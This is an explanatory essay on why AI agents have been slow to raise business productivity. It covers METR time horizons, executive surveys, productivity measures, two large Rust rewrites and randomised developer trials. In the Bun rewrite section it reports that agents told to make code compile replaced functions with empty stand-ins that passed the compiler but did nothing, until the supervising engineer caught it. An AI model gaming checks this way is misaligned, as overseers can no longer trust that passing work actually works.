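# The AI agent productivity gap: why working demonstrations have been slow to raise business productivity

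## What the gap is and how productivity is measured

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools, such as a web browser, a database or a code editor, with little human direction between steps. A chatbot answers a message and leaves the person to act on it. Definitions of an agent vary, and an OECD working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, compares the features they cite most often. Productivity is the ratio of what a firm or an economy produces to what it uses to produce it. The AI agent productivity gap is the difference between what agents can do in tests and demonstrations and the effect most businesses have so far seen on their own output.

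The best-known measure of AI agents' ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates an agent by the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, measured in hours of a human expert's work. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a figure of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that progress was continuing and had become harder to measure.

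In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years.

The two findings do not cover quite the same period or tools. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) draws on executives' answers from November 2025 to January 2026. Those answers covered AI of every kind, and the most common use was generating text. In January 2026 the longest time horizon that METR had measured was still about five hours. Part of the contrast therefore comes from comparing the agents of 2026 with the results of older and mostly simpler tools. This explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it. In November 2026 Peck (2026), in *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI*, quoted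 a workplace consultant, Brian Elliott, who said that almost every company had seen individuals report gains while the organisation saw hardly any results.

### From a demonstration to mass-scale use

Much of the confusion about agents comes from treating very different achievements as the same thing. A pump manufacturer, for example, might receive 2,000 supplier invoices a month. An agent could open each invoice, match it to the purchase order and delivery record, pick the right account, write to the supplier when the amounts disagree, and queue the payment.

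A prototype demonstration shows that an agent can do a task at least once, under conditions its makers chose. At this stage, the vendor runs the agent on twenty clean invoices in a copy of the accounting system, and it gets them right. A pilot is a limited trial on real work inside a firm, such as three months in one office with a clerk checking every entry before any money moves. In a production deployment, the agent does live work that the firm relies on, and someone is responsible for the result. Suppliers go unpaid if the agent stops, and the finance manager has to account for any duplicate payment. Mass-scale deployment means production use across a large share of a firm's work, or across many ordinary firms. The pump maker would also have agents in purchasing, payroll and order handling, or thousands of similar companies with old software and no AI engineers would have invoice agents.

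Success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next. In *Where's the holistic AI productivity data?*, Andrew (2026), who has worked on the web since 1996, observes that someone who knows little about software can use an agent to produce what looks like a working application but is really a mock-up or, at best, a handy personal tool. It takes an expert to tell the difference, and the agent was supposed to save that expert's time.

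Cost can also keep a firm from moving from one stage to the next. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve Board staff, point out that time horizons measure technical feasibility. Whether deployment pays also depends on the fixed cost of adjustment, which includes integration (connecting the agent to a firm's data, software, permissions and procedures), and on the cost of running the model each time. Suppose that integration costs the pump maker €60,000 and that the agent then saves €3,000 a month after running costs. The pump maker would recover its outlay in 20 months. A workshop with the same integration bill but a tenth of the invoices would need more than 16 years, so it would have little reason to deploy the agent, even though the agent would be equally capable there.

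### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

Economists use two main measures of productivity, and an agent can change them by very different amounts. Labour productivity is output per hour worked (or, more crudely, per worker). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, specifies real output, meaning output adjusted for price changes, and counts all hours at work, including coffee breaks and machine downtime but not paid holidays. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all measured inputs combined, chiefly labour and capital, where capital covers equipment, buildings and software.

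BLS's *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* explains the distinction with three firms that dig trenches. Alice employs ten people with hand tools. Bob employs two people and uses an excavator that costs as much as eight more workers. Carlos has the same number of workers and the same machine as Bob, but he organises the work better or his drivers are more skilled.

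| Firm | Miles dug per day | Workers | Excavator, in workers' cost | Miles per worker | Miles per unit of combined input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bob | 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Carlos | 1.5 | 2 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

Bob's labour productivity is five times Alice's, but his total factor productivity (TFP) is the same as hers because he has swapped one input for another of equal cost. Only Carlos produces more output per unit of total input.

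An agent can raise labour productivity without raising total factor productivity (TFP), which measures output against all inputs combined. For example, a hypothetical bookkeeping bureau processes 10,000 invoices a month using 1,000 staff hours at €40 an hour, with no other costs. It then rents an agent and does the same work in 600 hours. Labour productivity rises from 10 invoices an hour to nearly 17, a gain of 67%. If the agent costs €12,000 a month, total inputs fall from €40,000 to €36,000 and TFP rises by 11%. If it costs €16,000, TFP is unchanged. If it costs €20,000, TFP falls by 9% despite the same 67% gain in labour productivity.

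The measured gain from the same agent also depends on how output is defined. For the business sector as a whole, BLS uses value added, which is sales minus purchased energy, materials and services, including a rented agent. If the bureau charges €5 an invoice, the €12,000 agent raises its value added per hour from €50 to about €63, a gain of 27%.

For a whole economy, the two measures fit together in a formula that BLS derives from the growth accounting of the economist Robert Solow:

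*growth in labour productivity ≈ growth in TFP + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour) + (labour's share × growth in labour composition)*

Labour composition means the skill and experience of the workforce. If output per hour grows by 3%, capital per hour grows by 4%, the capital share is 0.4 and labour composition is unchanged, added capital accounts for 1.6 percentage points of the growth and TFP for the other 1.4. *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (International Business Times, 2026) reports Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the recent improvement in US output per hour to higher investment and heavier use of equipment and labour. A boom in building data centres can raise labour productivity through such investment before AI agents have proved useful.

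### What the usual substitutes measure

Companies rarely publish either measure, so reporters and vendors reach for numbers that sound similar.

Revenue per employee rises and falls with prices. If the bookkeeping bureau raises its fees by 5% and keeps its clients, revenue per employee goes up by 5% even though the bureau processes no more invoices. It also goes up if the bureau dismisses ten clerks and buys their work from a contractor. If competition forces the bureau to pass its savings on to clients as lower fees, output per hour rises but revenue per employee may not. Profit has the same problems and also depends on wages, interest and taxes. Peck reports figures from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, in which revenue per worker and profit margins were flat at the large American companies of the S&P 500 index outside the seven biggest technology firms. Slok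 concluded that AI had brought these companies no financial payoff. He may well be right, but the figures don't measure output per hour.

Saving workers' time raises productivity only if the firm cuts their hours or fills the time with something useful. Official statistics count a coffee break as work time, so a clerk who finishes the day's work at three but stays at the desk until five leaves measured labour productivity unchanged. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Alex Imas's running review of the research, cites a survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming in which workers' estimates implied that generative AI saved about 1.4% of all American working time. Bick, Blandin and Deming warned that workers may be taking that time as leisure.

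Lines of code are an even less direct measure of output, because customers pay for software that works and every added line needs upkeep. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the company produced more code per person as agents spread through it, and also closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. The sales figure is much more informative than the other two because a sale is something the firm exists to make, although it also depends on demand and price.

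### Task, worker, firm and economy

Researchers can look for a productivity gain at four levels: the single task, the worker, the firm and the whole economy. Most of the dispute about agents is over how much of the gain at one level fails to appear at the levels above it.

At the task level, the pump maker's agent halves the time a clerk spends entering an invoice, from six minutes to three. But entering invoices takes up 30% of the clerk's week, and the rest goes on telephoning suppliers, closing the monthly accounts and chasing approvals, so the agent frees only 15% of the week. If the clerk can fill that time with the same mix of work, output per clerk rises by about 18%. If every payment still waits for one manager's signature, output may not rise at all. The manager's approval is then a weak link, a step whose limited capacity holds back the output of the whole process.

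The clerk's gains can be lost at the level of the firm for different reasons. The company sells pumps, and the number of invoices depends on how much it buys, so processing them faster does not by itself produce more pumps. The firm gains if it needs fewer hours in accounts or moves people to work where it was short-staffed. Even then, the gain is modest. In a company of 200 people, needing one fewer full-time clerk raises output per worker by half a percent, which an executive answering a survey could easily round to zero. Soto and colleagues make the general point that a 10% improvement on a task need not bring a proportional gain to the firm if adjustment costs or bottlenecks elsewhere offset it.

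A productivity gain in a small part of the economy has little effect on the national figure. The University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson, in a guest post for the Economic Innovation Group, calculates a sector's contribution to national productivity growth as the sector's productivity growth multiplied by its share of all hours worked. A 5% gain in a sector with 4% of the hours adds 0.2% to national productivity, well within the range that other causes could produce. Some firm-level gains also cancel out in the national total, because a company that uses agents to win customers from a rival raises its own sales and lowers the rival's.

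Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, called the difference between task-level results and economy-wide outcomes "the central analytical challenge". A careful experiment can show a real gain on a task even when national statistics show none, but it cannot establish a national gain. A rise in national output per hour also does not establish that agents helped, because it can have unrelated causes.

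### Three explanations

Three broad accounts of the gap are in circulation, and the evidence that follows tests all of them.

One explanation is that the gains are real but delayed. Syverson argues that companies adopting AI have to train people, redesign procedures and reorganise. This intangible investment takes up working hours now, but standard accounts mostly don't count what it builds as output, so measured productivity can stall before it rises. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. History supports this explanation. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Board, note that fitting revolutionary technologies into an economy has historically taken a long time. Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics came years before the computer boom. The explanation's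 weakness is that flat figures today are consistent with it whether or not a rise is coming. It can be tested by comparing firms. If it is right, firms that have rebuilt their procedures around agents should pull ahead of firms that bought the same agents and changed nothing.

A second view is that the gains are real but small, because other steps limit output. Andrew thinks the need to review what an agent produces limits individual gains. Even at Anthropic, which has arranged its work around agents, Wilmers and colleagues found that reading everything their agents wrote would take non-technical employees half of their working week. The main question is whether such limits will last. Imas lists bottleneck tasks among the reasons why gains have been slow to reach the national figures, but expects reorganisation and better tools to loosen them. The small size of current gains does not settle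 the question. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, another Federal Reserve staff paper, judge the effect of AI on aggregate productivity growth to be small so far but think large and persistent effects are likely. If agents became much better over time and the output of the firms using them barely changed, that would suggest the gains will stay small.

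The remaining possibility is that the gains already exist but the statistics measure them poorly. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, explain that the American national accounts have no line item for AI, so economists have to estimate its effect indirectly. Soto and colleagues add that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so falling prices can distort the result. Some economists think the gains are now visible despite these problems. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) points to much faster productivity growth than usual in that sector since generative AI arrived. Imas, who had found no clear sign of gains in the aggregate data, changed position in March 2026 after a large upward revision. These figures cover AI in general and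 cannot isolate the effect of agents.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found that American executives perceive larger productivity gains than those measured at their firms. Either the measurements miss some of the gains or the executives overestimate them. Determining which is true requires comparing measured output with and without the agent.

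## Judging what a demonstration proves

One successful demonstration shows that an agent can do the task. A firm deciding whether to buy the agent still doesn't know how often it succeeds on ordinary cases, how much it costs to check the output, or whether anyone needs that output.

The pump maker's vendor showed its agent processing twenty clean invoices without a mistake. Even if those twenty had been a random sample of the firm's invoices, a perfect score would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 14%, or about 280 of the firm's 2,000 invoices a month. To rule out a failure rate above 1%, the firm would need about 300 random invoices in a row without an error. The vendor's sample was not random and included only clean invoices, so it provides no evidence about how the agent would handle the crooked scan or the supplier who bills two orders on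 one page.

TechTarget's *AI demos are not enterprise deployment plans*, a trade article, describes an agent that seems to have moved from demonstration to live use. Aeropuertos Argentina, which manages 35 airports, built an agent that combines weather, runway-sensor and supply data to draft work orders for clearing snow. People still make the final decision. The company reports that the agent cut the time spent on administrative work by 90%. That is believable for such a narrow job, but the value of the saving depends on how many hours the work took before.

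### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is much better evidence than a single showing, because it rests on a large set of tasks that people have also done. METR scores each task's difficulty by how long the human testers took, has the agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to their successes and failures. In its simplest form the curve is:

*probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)*

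Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that probability is one half. Because *h* measures human time, an agent with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in far less than 12 hours.

A 50% success rate is too low for most businesses, and the curve shows how much the horizon shrinks when the standard rises. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is, for illustration, 0.85, the agent would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person about 2 hours 20 minutes. For it to succeed on 99%, the tasks would have to be ones that take a person about three minutes. These rates are averages over different tasks of the same length. They don't show whether an agent would succeed every time on the same task, which is better discussed with the cost of errors.

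The three-minute figure also shows why it is risky to read too much into a fitted curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

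Cotra put the growth in time horizons from 2019 through 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a faster pace of one doubling every four months.

For the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added to the test tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and more open-ended tasks that call for judgment. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America, but the models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. One task was to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because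 a computer can check the answers. Such training is much harder where success is ill-defined or takes months to show.

The measurement problem had been growing all year. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR had to build longer ones as agents improved. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of tasks, and the new figures mostly fell within the old margins of error. By March, those margins had become a problem. Cotra explained that the tests contained few very long tasks, that the human times for many of those were guesses rather than measurements, and that the best models were solving nearly everything. A test that an agent almost always passes can't distinguish a strong agent from a much stronger one. Open-ended tasks avoid this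 problem, but people have to judge the results.

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting the failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error that large, a 12-hour horizon could be anything from about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time could be wrong too if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

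So the time horizon is good evidence that agents are improving quickly at software tasks with checkable answers. METR has run separate experiments to test whether developers get more done with AI.

### Two large rewrites

In two software projects in 2026, agents went well beyond a prototype demonstration by rewriting large programs that people were already using. These projects are among the strongest cases for agents, and the conditions that made them work are unusually well documented.

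Bun runs software written in JavaScript and TypeScript and gets more than 22 million downloads a month. It was written in 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, Bun's creator, used agents built on Anthropic's Claude to move the whole program to Rust in 11 days in May. Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner used a model the company had not yet released.

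Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Agents then translated three files as a trial before going on to all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 agents ran at once, in small groups. In each group, one agent wrote the code, two others saw only the changes and had instructions to find faults in them, and a fourth applied the corrections. The first full translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors. The agents worked through these as a queue, then turned to the failing tests.

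Those tests were Bun's great advantage. Because they are written in TypeScript rather than Zig, they could run against both the old program and the new one. The Linux suite alone had 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. In the two days after the first full automatic run, the number of failing test files dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed by hand that the tests were really running.

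The agents also needed an expert to supervise them. Two minutes into the main translation, they began overwriting one another's work, and Sumner stopped them and rewrote their instructions. Later, when told to make the code compile, some agents replaced the functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, which satisfy the compiler but do nothing useful. Sumner spotted this and told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds. He spent most of the 11 days reading output and correcting the process. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, called the result an "extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", which credits the engineer as much as the agents.

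Even with those tests, errors got through. Bun's published account lists 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port and broke after it), all since fixed. In one of them, a line of code ran normally in the developers' test version but was left out of the version built for users. The 11 days also cover only the work up to the merge, not a release. Eight weeks after the merge, and after 11 rounds of security review, the Rust version was still a preview for most users. But Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, had been running on it in production since 17 June, starting 10% faster on Linux, and few users noticed any change.

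The AI use came to about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner estimates that the same work by hand would have taken three engineers a year. But he adds that Bun's team would never have done the rewrite by hand, because it would have meant a year without new features or fixes. The agents therefore didn't save three salaries. The gain is whatever a more stable Bun is worth to its users, minus the cost of the port. That may be a lot, since the team counts 128 bugs fixed so far in the new version.

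InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) describes a slower migration at GitHub, which moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. Unlike Sumner, who replaced everything at once, GitHub replaced one part at a time, using a connecting layer that let old and new code run together, and kept releasing new versions throughout. It made the changes in 128 batches, with automated tests and human review.

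Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that the headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. The newsletter Engineer's Codex, in "The Codebase Rewrite is Back" (November 2026), adds that the engineer had a team supporting him. The $120,000 covers the models but not wages. One person reviewing all 800,000 lines in 14.5 working weeks would have to read nearly 1,400 lines an hour, so automated tests must have done much of the checking. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents", so, as with Bun, the comparison with a rewrite by hand overstates the saving.

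Both projects started with a working program that defined almost everything the new one should do. Automatic tests could catch most mistakes within minutes, with almost no human effort. The people in charge knew the software well enough to notice when code passed the tests without working properly. Each company also sells the agents it used or belongs to a company that does. Companies rarely publish long articles about rewrites they abandoned.

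Some office work comes close to these conditions. The pump maker has years of invoices with the entries its clerks made, so it could run an agent on last year's invoices and compare the agent's entries with the clerks' line by line. It has nothing similar for a sales proposal or a plan to reorganise the warehouse, so a person has to read the output and judge it.

### Tests on paid work

Most paid work is less tidy than translating a program. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out digital work, distinguishes tasks by their openness and persistence. Openness is how much the agent must find out for itself because nobody specified it beforehand. Persistence is whether the job ends when the agent delivers something or stays open while other people respond. Many standard tests involve little of either. In SWE-bench, for instance, an agent repairs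 software and automatic tests check the repair. An invoice dispute involves more of both, since the agent has to discover why the amounts disagree and then wait for the supplier's answer, which may reopen the question.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI launched in October 2025, tests agents on work that someone had bought. Its 240 projects come from freelance professionals in fields such as design, architecture and video. Human judges compare the agent's finished files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them. At launch, judges accepted the best agent's work on 2.5% of the projects. That score is no guide to what agents of late 2026 can do. The scoring rule is of more lasting value than the score. Under it, a nearly finished animation counts as a failure because a client can't use it.

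More recently, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark results with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how agents perform in their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, benchmarks would predict that the same models could complete tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI found in practice, and 41 times as long as Google found. Naam's figures imply practical time horizons of roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's chart would suggest.

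The exact multiples are unreliable, partly because METR did not measure the benchmark side of the comparison. Naam's comparison relies on an estimate from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Naam discusses objections to the choice of index, and also the objection that some tasks in the company data may have been impossible, which would shorten the practical horizon however good the agent was. Staff may also give agents vaguer requests than any benchmark would contain, but a business partly wants to know how agents handle such requests, since its own staff will make them too. Still, the gap would have to be far smaller for the benchmark figure to be a fair forecast of everyday work. METR's own results on judgment tasks also suggest that the benchmark figure overstates what agents can do in everyday work.

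### Questions to put to a demonstration

- Who chose the task, and did anyone need the result? A vendor will naturally pick a task that suits the agent. A customer who was already paying for the work is better evidence that it has value.
- How many attempts were there? An agent that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries, and a video of that success looks the same as a video of a reliable agent.
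- Who checked the result, and against what? Tests that existed before the agent started are harder to satisfy by accident than a quick look by the person who ran it.
- What human help did the agent get? This includes preparing the data, writing the instructions, restarting failed runs and repairing the output afterwards.
- What did it all cost? The bill for the model is usually the easiest part to find. The total also includes the failed attempts and the hours of the expert in charge, who in both rewrites was someone few firms could hire.

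## Testing whether agents speed up a worker

An agent that finishes a task quickly can still slow down the person using it. That person has to explain the task, wait for the result, check it and often repair it. Measuring the time saved or lost requires knowing how long the same person would have taken without the agent, which nobody can observe once the agent has done the job. Researchers estimate that time by running a randomised trial, comparing output before and after workers start using the agent, or asking the workers.

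In a randomised trial, the pump maker would toss a coin for each invoice and let the clerk use the agent only on heads. With enough invoices, the two sets of invoices will be about equally hard, so a difference in average time should come from the agent. This works only if clerks process the invoices as they come. A clerk who sets aside the hardest ones, hoping to use the agent on them later, biases the comparison. Tossing a coin for each clerk instead mostly avoids this problem, but one unusually fast clerk can then distort the result for a whole group.

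A company that has already decided to buy an agent seldom wants to withhold it from randomly chosen workers. Researchers therefore usually compare the change in output among people who got the agent with the change among similar people who didn't, over the same months. This comparison can mislead because early adopters often differ from everyone else in ways that affect their output.

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, show how misleading this can be. They studied 5,425 large firms that already used GitHub's platform for managing code, some of which went on to buy Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. A simple comparison linked buying Copilot to 1.8% more software engineers, but the buyers had been adding engineers before they bought it. So Raymond and Dillon turned to the dates on which each firm's existing GitHub contract came up for review. Those dates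 were in the contracts before Copilot launched, and an early review meant an early sales pitch. Among firms that bought because of the timing, technical hiring fell by 36%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 65%. Headcount and hiring aren't the same thing, and neither is productivity, but anyone relying on the first comparison would have got the wrong idea of what Copilot did. (Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.)

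Asking workers is the cheapest method, and METR's first trial of AI coding tools showed how far wrong it can go.

### Felt speed and measured speed

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers and paid them $150 an hour to work on software projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed work the project needed, such as bug fixes or new features, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The trial covered 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, between February and June 2025. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a chat and an agent mode, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial therefore tested a mixture of chatbot and early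 agent.

The effect is a simple ratio:

*change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1*

The developers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Beforehand, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively. For a task that takes two hours without AI, the developers' forecast equates to 91 minutes with AI, their later belief to 96 minutes, and the measured effect to 143 minutes.

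The trial also relied on times the developers reported themselves, but recording how long a job took is much easier than judging how long it would have taken some other way. Becker and colleagues also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how the developers spent their time.

Becker and colleagues had developers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI on it. This was the trial's great strength, because most earlier field studies had counted output. They object that such counts can rise without any more work getting done, since a developer can split one job into three. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) counted completed tasks in trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Each trial gave a random group of developers an assistant that suggested code completions, which is not an agent. Across 4,867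 developers, those who used the assistant completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. Some of the paper's authors worked at Microsoft, which sells such an assistant.

The 19% slowdown is not a good estimate for anyone else, even in 2025. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers knew them intimately. These developers were probably among the hardest people for an AI system to help. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown, found evidence for five, and noted that many of the factors were specific to this setting. The models are also long out of date.

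The 39-percentage-point gap between felt and measured speed is the more lasting result. It makes self-reports weak evidence on their own, though it doesn't prove that every self-report is too high by the same amount. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers whose median answer was that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR gave reasons to doubt the size of that figure.

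### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a larger group. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, but cautioned against relying heavily on them. The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, with each task again randomized. By then many open-source developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

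| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 (16 developers) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 developers returning from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so the raw results are compatible with no gain as well as a large one. The estimate for the returning developers changed from a slowdown to a speedup within a year, but their interval in the second trial overlaps slightly with the one from the first.

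These estimates are probably too low, because some of the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI were missing. More developers than before said they did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay, and some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

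Tossing a coin can't correct for this, because the developers withheld the tasks before the toss. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three, or 21.5% overall. If the developer submits only the seven, METR will measure a 5% saving, however carefully it runs the trial.

Some developers also dropped tasks after the random assignment, more often when they couldn't use AI. One finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. If the dropped tasks were the long and tedious ones, the measured average time without AI is too short.

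METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Time records had become unreliable, because a developer who starts an agent and works on something else for half an hour may not know which task to count that time toward. Some developers chose different kinds of task when they had agents, and some wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, which could bias the result in either direction.

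METR concluded that its estimates were likely a lower bound for these developers, and that AI was probably speeding them up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. That seems right, though the case rests partly on interviews and surveys, which the first trial had shown to be unreliable. The developers' refusals to work without AI are more persuasive than the interviews because they meant giving up pay. But people also refuse to give up tools that make work more pleasant without making it faster. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber, which could refer to speed or comfort.

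### Comparing one model with another

One way round the problem is to let everybody use AI and vary only the model. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning an AI model. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

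The design avoids two of the problems that spoiled the second trial, because participants never have to work without AI and can't hold back a task when there is only one. METR also measured the result by how fast the script ran, so participants couldn't gain by splitting up the work.

However, the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with working by hand. If Opus 4.6 made this job twice as fast as working by hand, Fable 5 would make it about 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 made no difference, Fable 5 would make it 1.8 times as fast. A firm deciding whether to upgrade could use the 1.8 ratio between the models, but a firm deciding whether to use agents at all would still need a comparison with hand work. The ratio may also be much lower for a task such as settling a dispute with a supplier, where a computer can't check the result as it can check whether a script runs faster.

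### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

Microsoft researchers studied agents in everyday programming on a much larger scale, but without random assignment. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers as the company introduced Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Developers start both agents from a text terminal, and both can edit files and run commands with little supervision. Engineers who adopted them early merged 24% more pull requests than the researchers would have expected without the agents. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review, and merging it adds the changes to the shared program.

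The 24% depends on an estimate of what these engineers would have done without the agents. Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January 2026 with a sample of engineers who never used the tools, divided into ten groups. They modelled statistically how the adopters' daily output had moved with that of the ten groups over the previous 461 days, then used the groups' output over the next 115 days to predict the adopters' output for the same period. The adopters' actual output was 24.0% higher than predicted, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

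This method removes the effect of anything that affects both kinds of engineer, such as holidays or a company-wide deadline, but not of causes that affect only the adopters. If people tend to take up an agent just as they begin a stretch of heavy coding, the method attributes the extra coding to the agent. As a check, the researchers pretended that the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025 and found an effect of −1.1%, indistinguishable from zero. So the adopters weren't already pulling ahead in the autumn, though the check can't rule out that something else changed for them in January.

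The gain didn't clearly fade, as a novelty effect would have. It was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But four months is a short time. The researchers stopped at the end of April because Microsoft was about to move most engineers off Claude Code, and forced switching would have muddled the data.

The same engineers also merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the agents on three days, and 50% more in weeks when they used them on five or more, than in weeks when they didn't use them. Comparing engineers with themselves accounts for the possibility that better engineers use agents more. But an engineer will use a programming tool more, and merge more code, in a week spent programming than in a week full of meetings. Murphy-Hill and colleagues call the pattern an association rather than a cause, but note that related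 research that accounted for effort still found gains.

How far the 24% extends depends on who tried the agents and who kept using them. Having colleagues who used Copilot CLI was the strongest predictor of trying it. An engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager had used it as when none had. The researchers counted engineers as having stayed if they used it on at least five of their first 14 days. Engineers who had created two or more pull requests per week before the rollout had 31% higher odds of staying than those who had created none. Those who already used Copilot inside their code editor were more likely to try the new tool but somewhat less likely to stay with it, perhaps because they could go back to a familiar one.

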